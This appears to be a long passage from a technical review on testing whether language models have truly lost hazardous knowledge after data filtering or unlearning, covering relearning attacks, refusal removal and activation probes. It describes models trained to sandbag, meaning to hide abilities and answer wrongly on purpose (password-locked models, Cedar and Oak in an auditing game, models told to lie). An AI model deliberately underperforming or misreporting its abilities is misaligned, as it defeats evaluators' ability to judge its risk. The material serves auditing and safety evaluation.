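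Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the hiding begins. In an experiment with very small models, those that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training eventually recovered it, but they needed two to four times as many examples as those that had learned to hide it later. A password is a simple rule, however, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be less "salient", meaning the model shows them less readily. They had trained their models specifically to do well with the password, which may have made the abilities easier to bring out.

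All of this concerns training on the tested task, which is different from removing refusals. Removing refusals had also seemed to recover hidden performance. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Benton and colleagues (2024) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) recovered it from password-locked models by training them to comply with harmful requests. Edits to a model's internal activity have had mixed results. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found a single edit that restored hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs with simpler kinds of lock but failed on models whose lock relied on circuit-breaking.

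### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic test so far, which the Institute ran with outside partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to work out which ones did. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks, and Oak did so only on hacking challenges. When the testers could only question the models and inspect their activations, they judged one of the five correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one safe to deploy. Once they could also train the models, they judged two correctly.

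The testers also tried removing refusals by training the models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's scores improved and most got worse, so the training recovered none of what Cedar and Oak were hiding. The testers tried other training settings after the game, but these made no real difference.

Taylor and Bloom acknowledge in an informal commentary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, that this contradicts the earlier successes. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used compliance examples much closer to the tests, so some of the recovery may have come from training on similar tasks rather than from removing refusals. For an auditor of a data filter, compliance examples close to the test may teach the model part of what is being tested, while unrelated examples may fail to reveal hidden knowledge.

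Training on a single correct answer from the test itself worked much better, restoring the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it also improved some honest models, one of which gained 10 percentage points on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges, but the password alone raised its score by only 13, so most of the gain can't have come from the ability the lock was hiding. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, concludes that such training removes sandbagging reliably but is less reliable for detecting it. Judging a filter requires detection, because the tester needs to find out what the model knew before this training.

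The testers also made the opposite error with Yew, one of the honest models. Yew was a small Llama model that looked larger because it was padded with layers that did nothing. It had no hidden ability, but the testers were 95% confident that it was sandbagging, partly because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. A filtered model could raise the same suspicion, since it does worse on virology than its size and other scores would suggest.

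Under the rules, training could lower an honest model's score by no more than five points. Taylor and colleagues explain that they couldn't reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability, so a larger drop might have been unintended sandbagging. The game therefore couldn't include a model with knowledge removed, and its results don't show whether testers could tell such a model from Cedar.

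A model could end up failing biology exams on purpose, even though developers have little obvious reason to train it to do so. One safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tested trains a model to comply with harmful requests but answer them incompetently. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow unlearning, or anti-refusal training that deals only with explicit refusals, could also cause sandbagging by mistake. An auditor's edit to reveal knowledge could then replace a refusal with a bad answer, which looks much more like ignorance. They did not test this possibility. After the edit, the smaller Qwen model similarly refused less and gave more false answers, though it was already giving false answers beforehand.

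### Famous facts and rare ones

The censored facts are well known, because Casademunt and colleagues asked for questions on the best-known aspects of each subject and left facts that GPT-4.1 mini rarely mentioned out of their answer key. Training data drawn from a large part of the web will cover the Tiananmen protests many times, in many wordings. A filter against weapons-related knowledge targets specialist facts that may appear in only a few documents. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall obscure facts less reliably, so in this respect a test that misses 42% of well-known facts would probably miss a larger share of rare ones.

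Other differences make the political facts harder to recover than technical facts about viruses. False official accounts of the political events are widely available, and a censored model has been trained by its developer to favor them. Few technical facts about viruses have a competing official version, so a model that stops refusing is less likely to answer falsely. The researchers also chose questions that Qwen tended to answer falsely, while the usual safety training for hazardous biology trains a model to decline. Removing refusals should work better on a model that only declines than it did on the smaller Qwen.

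These differences have opposite effects, and no published measurement shows which matters more. An auditor therefore can't use the 42% to correct a WMDP score. Tests on password-locked models don't provide a correction either, because most of them involve skills such as coding and reasoning. A skill may come back all at once after a single example, whereas a model has to recall each isolated fact separately.

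The unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* is a closer match, since it was trained on the specialist biology text that was removed from the filtered models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues also made versions of it with circuit-breaking, which suppresses that knowledge. But circuit-breaking scrambles a model's activations instead of training it to refuse, so tests on these versions can't measure how much hidden biology knowledge would be missed by removing refusals from a model with ordinary refusal training.

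## How fast and how widely knowledge returns with further training

O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-breaking models are better suited to trying out a different test, relearning, in which researchers train a model a little on a subject and measure how much knowledge returns. Removing refusals addresses only one way of suppressing knowledge, while retraining can also bring back knowledge that a model scrambles or misstates. But the training also teaches the model, so if it does better at virology after reading about virology, it may be drawing on what it already knew or repeating what it has just read.

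### Facts shown and facts held out

Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced a method for telling whether retraining teaches a model new facts or recovers facts it had already stored. The method retrains the model on one set of facts, $T$, and tests it on a held-out set, $V$. A better score on $V$ means that the model had already stored those facts, whereas retraining could have taught it the facts in $T$.

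Training on some facts can bring back others because unlearning usually treats them all alike. A model that has learned a general tendency to answer such questions incorrectly will lose some of that tendency when researchers train it to answer a few correctly. If scores rise only on the facts in the training set $T$, the simplest explanation is that the model learned them from this training.

The facts have to be independent of each other, which rules out a lot of test material. The years of major twentieth-century events work well, since knowing one date is little help in guessing another. WMDP works less well because some of its questions draw on the same information and others test skills. Deeb and Roger therefore had to remove some questions before using it. If a tester split the original exam at random, training on one part could teach the model some of the answers in the other.

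They retrained the original model in the same way as the unlearned one and compared the two:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Their figure of at least 88% is the recovery rate for facts from pretraining. It slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scored 70% on four-option questions. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 62%, but a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. Counting only the part of each score above chance would lower the 88% to 81%. On either measure, most of the knowledge was still there.

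Deeb and Roger also checked their test on models whose knowledge they controlled, using random birth years for invented people. They first retrained a model that had never been taught any of these years. Its best score on the held-out years was 31.2%, but that was the highest of several attempts, so luck may explain much of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing. The test therefore showed little sign of knowledge in a model that had none.

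For the opposite check, the researchers needed a model that certainly stored the birthdays but didn't give them when asked. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each with its own weights. The researchers trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until it got 98% right. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

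These checks are stronger than most in this field, but fine-tuning on invented birthdays is a poor imitation of how a model learns virology. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, two of their three unlearning methods seemed to remove most of them permanently, although the same methods had only hidden facts learned in pretraining. They suspect that facts learned through fine-tuning are stored less deeply and so are easier to erase.

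The test can also miss knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the model's weights, recovering some facts might do nothing to recover the rest. The test works only for separate facts, and a skill such as coding is hard to divide into parts that don't help with each other. The same is probably true of much of the practical knowledge in laboratory work.

### Training on unrelated material

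Researchers can also avoid teaching the model the answers by training it on unrelated data. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried this after applying RMU and another unlearning method to hazardous knowledge, and performance recovered almost completely. Without any further training, rewording the questions or putting five examples in the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

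O'Brien and colleagues did the same with their paired biology models, which makes the result easier to interpret. Circuit breaking adds a small set of new weights to a finished model and trains them with two aims. Let $h(x)$ be the activations that a text $x$ produces before this training and $h'(x)$ the activations afterwards. On harmless text, $h'(x)$ should stay close to $h(x)$. On hazardous text, the two should satisfy

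$$h(x) \cdot h'(x) \approx 0,$$

which means that their directions have a similarity of about zero, so the model can no longer process the text as it used to. The original weights don't change, and the knowledge in them is presumably intact.

When the researchers fine-tuned an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking on text unrelated to hazardous biology, the protection quickly stopped working. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on the same test. The training therefore distinguished a model that certainly had the knowledge from models of the same size that almost certainly lacked most of it.

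The flat scores are also a reason to think that fine-tuning a filtered model to stop refusing wouldn't give it knowledge it had never acquired, because the training material doesn't have to mention biology.

A flat score is less informative when there is no such pair of models to compare. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small Llama model forget the answers to 100 questions on five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. Their own method trains the model to answer "No idea". They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly for any of many wordings of the question. The original model knew 76% of the facts by this measure. They then retrained the unlearned models on either unrelated facts or related historical facts that the models were meant to keep.

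| Unlearning method | Known after unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| "No idea" method | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| "No idea" method, twice as much unlearning | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The RMU result is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Unrelated training restored almost all the knowledge that Doshi and Stickland had removed from their models with RMU, but it restored almost none in the RMU model tested here. Deeb and Roger recovered most held-out facts from RMU models by training on some of the other forgotten facts. The studies used different facts, models and scoring, so it isn't clear why the results differ. But if a tester had tried only unrelated training on this RMU model, the two-point rise in its score would have been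 little reason to conclude that the knowledge was gone.

A score can also rise without any knowledge returning. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made two small models unlearn facts about celebrities, then retrained them on a fraction of those facts or on unrelated instructions. They tested each model only on the three-option questions it had got wrong after unlearning, so every model started at zero. If the retraining only shuffled a model's guesses, about a third of its answers would still be right.

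After unlearning with the existing methods, training on unrelated instructions raised the Llama model's accuracy to between 14% and 33%, an increase that shuffled guesses could explain. Training on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest to 53% after RMU and 68% after gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training. Guessing can't easily explain those gains. A control model that had never read about these celebrities would have shown how much of the smaller gains to discount.

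Yang and colleagues explain the recovery much as Jain and colleagues' wrapper hypothesis would. They estimated how much each part of the network raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. Most unlearning methods had mainly added parts that lowered it and left the parts that raised it active. Retraining disturbs the added parts, so the answer returns.

### Filtered models under direct training

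O'Brien and colleagues also trained their filtered models on text about hazardous biology, including much of what the filter had removed. The models resisted relearning this material for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards had withstood, and more training than any earlier study in their comparison had used in such a test.

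The researchers didn't hold any facts out of the training text, which covered the same subject as the exam. A filtered model that caught up with the unfiltered one would therefore have shown only that it could learn. The filtered models' slow progress is more informative, because we would expect knowledge that was merely hidden to return early, as it did in the circuit-breaking models even after unrelated training.

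Rathi and Radford measured how much further training on medical text their models needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. Among the largest models, the one trained with medical words removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the one unlearned with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

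The last figure looks discouraging for document filters, the kind developers are most likely to use, but O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found a gap of more than ten times. One likely reason for the difference is that loss also reflects vocabulary and style, while an exam on specialist biology depends mostly on facts. The subjects also differ, and the pages that a document filter lets through contain plenty of everyday medicine but probably very little specialist virology.

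The models' losses also fell in different ways, which the finishing time does not show. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, and its loss fell steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. A steep early fall suggests that training is uncovering knowledge the model already had, and a gradual fall suggests that the model is learning it. But some of the RMU model's fall must come from undoing the disturbance that RMU introduced, because the model began by predicting medical text worse than models that had hardly read any.

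Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtering and unlearning widened with model size. Larger models of every kind needed less retraining relative to their original training, but that proportion fell fastest for models unlearned with RMU.

Developers can also keep a subject in the training data and control where the model stores it. In gradient routing, text on the chosen subject adjusts only a reserved part of the weights, which the developer deletes after training. One version, published in December 2025, needed seven times as many steps of further training as RMU to regain baseline performance on the removed subject. It also worked better than data filtering when some documents were mislabeled.

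A model can resist retraining much as a filtered model does even if it read about the subject, and perhaps learned it well, before that knowledge was deleted. An outsider therefore can't conclude from strong resistance that the developer filtered the data. At most, it suggests that little of the knowledge is left in the weights.

### Why the speed needs a control

Relearning the subject took seven times as long as it did after RMU, but RMU is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how long a model with no trace of the subject would take. Deeb and Roger consider this the main problem with using speed as evidence, because without that information nobody can tell whether a given number of training steps is fast or slow.

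Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, had such a model for comparison, because they worked with image generators small enough to train again from scratch. They made one generator forget the handwritten digit 1 and another forget male faces. For each, they trained a control that had never seen the forgotten images. They then briefly trained every model on a few of those images and counted how many of its new pictures showed the forgotten digit or male faces. If $p$ is that share for the unlearned model and $c$ the share for the control, the measure is

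$$r = \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{|c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}|}.$$

An unlearned model has $r = 1$ if it relearns exactly as fast as a control model that never saw the images. For faces, $r$ was between 1.3 and 1.5 with all four unlearning methods, so the unlearned models relearned faster than the control and had probably kept some of what they had learned. For the digit, $r$ was around 0.3 with most methods, which means relearning was slower than in the control.

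The slow relearning of the digit seems to be weaker evidence of real forgetting than Mandal and Gottwald take it to be. A model that had only lost the digit should relearn it about as fast as the control, which would put $r$ near 1. A value of 0.3 suggests that the unlearning left an obstacle to relearning, and traces of the digit could remain behind it. Each value comes from a single run and a sample of 128 images, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but the difference between the two sets of images is large.

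The controls also learned to produce the missing images after very little training. A generator that can draw women's faces has already learned most of what it needs to draw men's. Similarly, a model trained on filtered data still has general knowledge of biology, chemistry and English, so it may learn a filtered topic from a few documents. Without a control, a tester could mistake this fast learning for knowledge the model already had. The mistake is more likely with larger models, which learn more from each example.

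The same comparison works for exam scores on held-out facts. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the tested model's scores before and after retraining, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are those of a control that never saw the subject, then

$$(a_1 - a_0) - (c_1 - c_0)$$

is roughly the gain that comes from stored knowledge. The second bracket covers whatever the training taught indirectly, along with any improvement in taking exams. In the birthday experiment, it was about six points at most.

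The control has to resemble the tested model in size and general knowledge, or a difference between the two may have some other cause. For a large commercial model, only the developer could realistically train a control, and it would cost about as much as the model itself. The choice of held-out facts therefore matters more for outsiders. If the facts are impossible to guess and the further training reveals nothing about them, a control should gain almost nothing, so the tester can more safely do without one. Measuring how fast knowledge returns still requires a control.

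### Slow relearning without missing knowledge

In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the more thoroughly unlearned version of their "No idea" model on the forgotten questions from two of the five historical topics, then tested it on the 60 from the other three. It got 3 right at first, then 8, and 9 after the longest training. The original model knew 76% of all 100 questions, so it probably knew about 45 of these 60.

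The nine correct answers are good evidence that the model had kept at least some of the facts, because the answers are particular names, dates and places, and training on one topic reveals little about another. The 51 wrong answers are more ambiguous, because the model may have lost those facts or may have learned to say "No idea" separately for each topic, so that practice on two topics didn't carry over to the rest. Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by also retraining the model on up to half of the Salem questions. It then got at most one held-out Salem question right, but each test held out only 10 to 18.

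In their other results, training on neighbouring facts brought the share of known facts back to 23% after the usual amount of unlearning, but to only 3% after twice as much. The scores alone don't show whether the extra unlearning erased the remaining knowledge or hid it more thoroughly.

A model can also fail to regain knowledge because it no longer works. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by the same amount and measured how much each version's WMDP accuracy rose. Five versions regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. The other six regained about one point or less, so they would all look resistant on this measure alone.

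None of the six was a success. Three had hardly changed in the first place, so they had no lost accuracy to regain. The remaining three had collapsed, with scores near chance on hazardous subjects and badly reduced scores on general ones. To tell these cases apart, Ataee and Triantafillou estimated how sensitive each weight is to a given collection of texts $C$:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

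where $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$ and $\theta_i$ is one of the weights. They then measured how much this pattern had changed since before the unlearning. On general text, it had shifted by 11 to 15% in the collapsed models and by about 2% or less in the five that recovered.

Nobody can calculate such a shift for a filtered model, because there is no earlier version that knew the subject. An exam on general subjects can also check for a collapse in general ability, though less precisely. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did about as well on general subjects as the unfiltered one, so such a collapse can't explain why they resisted retraining.

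The five models that recovered regained different amounts of accuracy, partly because they had lost different amounts. One unlearning method had lowered accuracy on the hazardous subjects by only 9% of its original value, while the most effective had lowered it by 54%. A small gain after retraining can therefore mean that the unlearning had lowered accuracy very little, which is a good reason to also report the scores from before the unlearning.

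A model's collapse doesn't prove that its knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, yet retraining still brought back much of what it was meant to forget. So if a badly damaged model doesn't regain its knowledge, the tester has learned almost nothing about what the model has stored.

Weak retraining can also make knowledge look missing. RepNoise, a safeguard designed to make a model hard to retrain, adds noise to the activations that harmful text produces. When Deeb and Roger tested it with a wider search than they used for other methods, they reached the same held-out accuracy as when they retrained the original model. A tester who had stopped the search earlier could have reported that the knowledge was missing.

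Learning speed and test scores can give opposite indications of how much a model knows. The false biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used often raised their filtered models' WMDP scores, but also seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn real biology.

### Inability as a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind is based on the model's inability to do the dangerous thing even if someone removes its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works in which researchers argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence of this inability, since it would suggest that the network lacks the parts needed for the harmful behaviour.

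Failed attempts to restore filtered knowledge make it more likely that a model cannot regain it, but no number of them proves this, and a single success disproves it for the knowledge restored. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests set only a lower limit on how badly their models could behave, and that other kinds of tampering would probably make the models behave worse.

The argument is most convincing for a model whose weights the developer keeps private. Most people can then only send it prompts, while the developer can test it by retraining, which brings out knowledge much more effectively. If extensive retraining fails to restore the knowledge, a clever prompt is unlikely to succeed. But a prompt can contain the missing facts, and the filtered models could use those well. The argument therefore covers only what the model can supply from memory.

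Anyone who downloads an open model can do everything the testers did and then train it further. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think it would be harder to get good training material, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. They don't know how well a model would learn from material that took less effort to prepare. For open models, then, resistance to retraining shows how much money and effort it takes to supply the knowledge. It doesn't show that the model can't acquire it.

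Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of tampering than models with either safeguard alone. But none of the safeguards held when the model was both retrained and given the relevant passage with each question. A developer who tested these two methods only separately, then claimed the model lacked the capability, would have missed this failure.

Why a model resists further training also affects how long a safety case will hold. If the model has the knowledge and is merely hard to retrain, the first person to find a method that works may recover nearly all of it at once, as happened with RepNoise. If the knowledge is missing, a better method still has to supply it. Two models could therefore withstand the same number of training steps today and carry quite different risks a year later. A long series of failed attempts can't show whether a model still has the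 knowledge, but a comparison with a matched control, or a record of what the filter removed, might.

The results from *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they tested only multiple-choice knowledge. A leading model has far more general science to build on, and the trend that Rathi and Radford found suggests it would need proportionally less retraining to catch up. A developer making an inability case for such a model would need to repeat the tests at that size.

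## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activity

Reading a model's activations doesn't change its weights. Retraining does, so a tester who retrains a model always has to ask whether the training supplied the answer. The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe works on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property in a form that a simple rule can find.

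A model can compute an answer without giving it. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden factual knowledge, describes cases in which a model perfectly knows an answer by an internal measure but is very unlikely to write it even once in many attempts. Part of the explanation may lie in how a model chooses its words. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, point out that the last step can hide information completely. In that step, the model multiplies its final activations $R$ by a table of weights $W$, adds constants $b$ to get a score for each possible next word, and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If moving the activations along some direction $v$ raises every score equally, then for any amount $\alpha$

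$$\text{softmax}(W(R+\alpha v)+b) = \text{softmax}(WR+b).$$

At that step, a fact encoded along $v$ does not affect the next word, but a probe can still read it. This proves that facts can be hidden this way, but not that this is common.

Finding a property in the activations also doesn't show that the model relies on it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats reliance as a separate question, which researchers can answer only by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

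### Recognising the right option

In September 2026, Dingeto adapted a forensic method, the Concealed Information Test, to language models. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. In Dingeto's version, the model's activations take the place of the suspect's reaction, and the wrong options of a multiple-choice question serve as the decoys.

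The researcher first asks the model questions when it has no reason to hide anything, and keeps those it gets right. For each of these questions, the researcher records the activations at the last token of every option as the model reads the prompt. The next step is to subtract the average for the wrong options from the activations for the correct one, then average the result over all the questions:

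$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j \neq c(q)} x_{q,j}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the set of questions the model knows, $x_{q,j}$ is the list of activations for option $j$ of question $q$, $c(q)$ is the correct option and $k_q$ is the number of options. The result, $w$, is a direction that points from options the model treats as wrong towards those it treats as right. To test a new question, the researcher scores each option by how far its activations point along $w$,

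$$r_j = x_{q,j} \cdot w,$$

and takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises.

The method needed only ten known questions to read the right option 82% of the time in a Gemma 2 model with about 9 billion parameters. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output.

The direction also carried over between subjects. When Dingeto calculated it from MMLU, the general exam, the direction identified the right option on WMDP questions 80% of the time. An auditor could therefore use general questions to calculate a direction for a filtered model, which may have learned too few answers on the filtered subject to calculate one from those.

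In the main experiment, Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method's accuracy at picking the right option was 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model, when the model knew the answer, and 0.28 to 0.40 when it did not. Guessing would give 0.25.

If a question has only two options and the model always lies, a probe can score high on such a test by detecting which answer the model is about to give and picking the other. One two-option probe scored 0.985 this way, and fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. The new method passed the same check. Pushing the activations of a wrong option along $w$ also made the Gemma model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore makes some use of the direction, although the effect is modest and Dingeto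 doesn't claim that the model needs it.

The two groups of questions differ by definition, because a question counts as known only if the model's honest answer is correct. On the other questions, the method probably finds whichever wrong option the model favours. The method is best understood as a way to read the model's honest best guess when the model gives a different answer.

If a model only refuses to answer, requiring a single-letter answer is a simpler way to get its guess than using the probe. Epifantsev and colleagues found that this requirement made refusals almost disappear in two small models. The probe is more useful for a model that picks wrong letters on purpose, because removing refusals may not fix that.

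### Hidden answers and unlearned ones

Dingeto also tried the method on models that other researchers had trained to hide what they knew, and on models that had undergone unlearning. The "unknown questions" column gives the accuracy on questions the model did not know the answer to.

| Model | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
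| Gemma 2, trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2, password-locked by another team | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, circuit-breaking by another team | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 after RMU (0.85 before) | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 after RMU (0.85 before) | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The password-locked model gave wrong answers, but its activations still identified the right option almost every time. However, the hiding was also detectable from this model's outputs. Both models from the other team gave their wrong answers with low confidence, so a detector that used only the output probabilities did about as well as one that used the activations. A detector that combined the two did best. The activations were clearly better only when a model lied confidently. In one such test, the output-based detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) as the lies became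 more confident, while the activation-based detector stayed near 0.95.

Unlearning had a very different effect. After RMU, the probe's accuracy on questions the Gemma model could previously answer fell almost to its accuracy on questions the model could never answer. The probe still worked in a control test on the same model, so a failed probe can't explain the drop.

When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, accuracy on that subject dropped to 0.34, but it also dropped from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Other teams' unlearned models had lost even more outside the intended subject. A low reading, like a low exam score, can therefore come from damage to a neighbouring subject.

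### Why unlearned knowledge can look absent and still return

The fall to baseline seems to contradict the retraining experiments, in which Deeb and Roger brought back most of the knowledge that RMU and other methods had supposedly removed. Both results can be right, because the two tests examine different things. Let $h_\theta(q)$ be the activations that a model with weights $\theta$ produces on question $q$. A probe looks for the answer in $h_\theta(q)$. Retraining changes the weights by some amount $\delta$ and looks for the answer in what the model does with

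$$h_{\theta+\delta}(q).$$

The probe measures only current activations, so it can miss knowledge that retraining would easily recover from the weights. RMU disturbs the same activations that the probe reads. If the disturbance hides the answer without removing what the model needs to compute it, the probe will find nothing until further training undoes the disturbance. Dingeto presents the result only as a property of the model in its current state.

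The difference also determines how much each outcome proves. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question that contains no clues to it. The activations depend only on the weights and the question, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the weights do:

$$I(h_\theta(q); Y) \le I(\theta; Y).$$

Deeb and Roger use the right-hand side to define whether knowledge is gone. A probe that reliably finds the answer shows that the weights contain it, but the weights may still contain the answer even if the probe finds nothing.

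The condition about clues is hard to meet with WMDP because the longest option is often the right one, and a probe that reads the end of each option might well pick up its length. Accuracy above 25% on a filtered model would therefore not by itself show that the filter had failed. The auditor would need to compare that accuracy with a baseline, preferably from a model that certainly lacks the knowledge.

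A simple probe can also miss information that the activations hold in a more complicated form. In one experiment in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), linear probes could barely detect a feature after training had suppressed it. A more flexible classifier still scored about 0.72, compared with 0.93 before the suppression and 0.5 for guessing. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced that classifier to chance, so the remaining trace was faint.

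Reisizadeh and colleagues found something similar in unlearned language models. Li and colleagues had shown that the unlearning method RMU was robust to linear probes on the WMDP benchmark. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a decoder for each layer to generate a full answer from that layer's activations. On the biology questions, this approach recovered more from the RMU model than from models unlearned in other ways, even though RMU had lowered the multiple-choice score the most.

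They also give a harmless example from a set of news articles. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoders, applied to a layer shortly before the output, all gave the correct year, 2005.

This is evidence that a low score from Dingeto's method doesn't mean that the activations lack the knowledge. But a decoder that can write full answers can also learn facts itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their decoder on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. For one benchmark, the 400 questions concerned only 20 invented authors, so most of the test questions were probably about authors the decoder had already trained on. Some of the WMDP questions overlap too.

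A flexible probe's ability to learn helps it find hidden information, but also makes it harder to tell whether that information came from the model or from the probe's own training. Training the same probe on a model whose training data excluded the material would show how much the probe could learn without the model's knowledge.

Circuit-breaking alters activations as RMU does, but probe accuracy on the Gemma model with circuit-breaking was still 0.90. Whether a probe can detect knowledge that a safeguard suppresses seems to depend on which activations the safeguard changes and by how much. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe that works on one kind of suppression will work on another.

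### Scattered activations and invented authors

Dingeto's method tests whether a model can pick out one correct option. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues test a model's knowledge of a whole topic, such as Harry Potter. They expect questions on a familiar topic to shift the activations in a consistent direction, and questions on an unfamiliar one to shift them in scattered directions. They call this scatter "activation fragmentation".

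To measure it, they take a question with its answer and make a copy with the names changed, such as Harry Potter to Alex Ryden and Hogwarts to Crystal Academy. They then subtract the copy's activations from the original's. Features the two texts share, such as grammar, should mostly cancel out, leaving what the original names contributed.

They repeat this for about a hundred questions, divide the differences into ten batches and find the average direction $d_b$ of each batch. One of their main measures is the average squared distance between these directions. Because each has length 1, this equals

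$$D = 2 - 2\bar{c},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity between two batches. $D$ is 0 if every batch points the same way and 2 if the batches are unrelated on average.

Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about the Harry Potter novels with 100 about authors whom a language model had invented for an unlearning benchmark. No model can have learned about these invented authors from its pretraining data, and all ten models tested scored zero on the questions about them. At one layer for which they list every result, $D$ ranged from 0.22 to 1.15 for Harry Potter and from 0.89 to 1.54 for the invented authors. It was lower for Harry Potter in all ten models, though by only 0.035 in one.

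The result depends partly on the choice of measure and layer. At the same layer, a related measure gave the wrong order in two Qwen2.5 models. All ten models came out in the expected order on the main measures when Peleg and colleagues chose the layer with the widest gap for each measure. That choice makes the method look better than it would for someone who didn't already know which topic was familiar. At a fixed layer four fifths of the way through each model, the gap was still statistically significant, but it was about 3 times the typical spread between models, compared with 19 times at the best layer.

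The larger problem is that the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the models have learned the answers. The Harry Potter questions share one fictional world and a fixed cast, so the same few substitutions recur. If most questions replace "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden", the differences will tend to point the same way, perhaps even in a model trained on no text about Harry Potter.

The benchmark has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. A random sample of 100 questions would cover about 80 of them, and Peleg and colleagues gave each author a different substitute name. The differences would scatter because the names differ, whether or not the model knew anything about the authors. Their comparison of the same invented authors with Star Wars has the same problem, because Star Wars is also a single world with a recurring cast. They acknowledge that swapping names could create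 artefacts from the words themselves, but they don't report the two comparisons that would settle this: an invented world with a fixed cast, and a large group of real authors whom the models know.

Fame is another difference. The name Harry Potter appears many times in a model's training data, so the model may respond to it strongly without having learned much of the plot. The ten models answered only 4 to 32% of the Harry Potter questions correctly. The smallest Gemma model got the fewest right but had the least scattered activations, with $D$ at 0.22. The Qwen2.5 model that got the most right had one of the highest values, 1.12. If the measure tracked how many facts a model knows, we would expect roughly the opposite. Differences between model families could account for some of this, but the measure seems to reflect familiarity with a topic at least as much as knowledge of the facts.

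### Predicting what an attack recovers

Peleg and colleagues also tested whether scattered activations after unlearning mean the knowledge is harder to bring back. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three topics, then tried four kinds of attack on the resulting models, including putting related examples in the prompt and steering activations.

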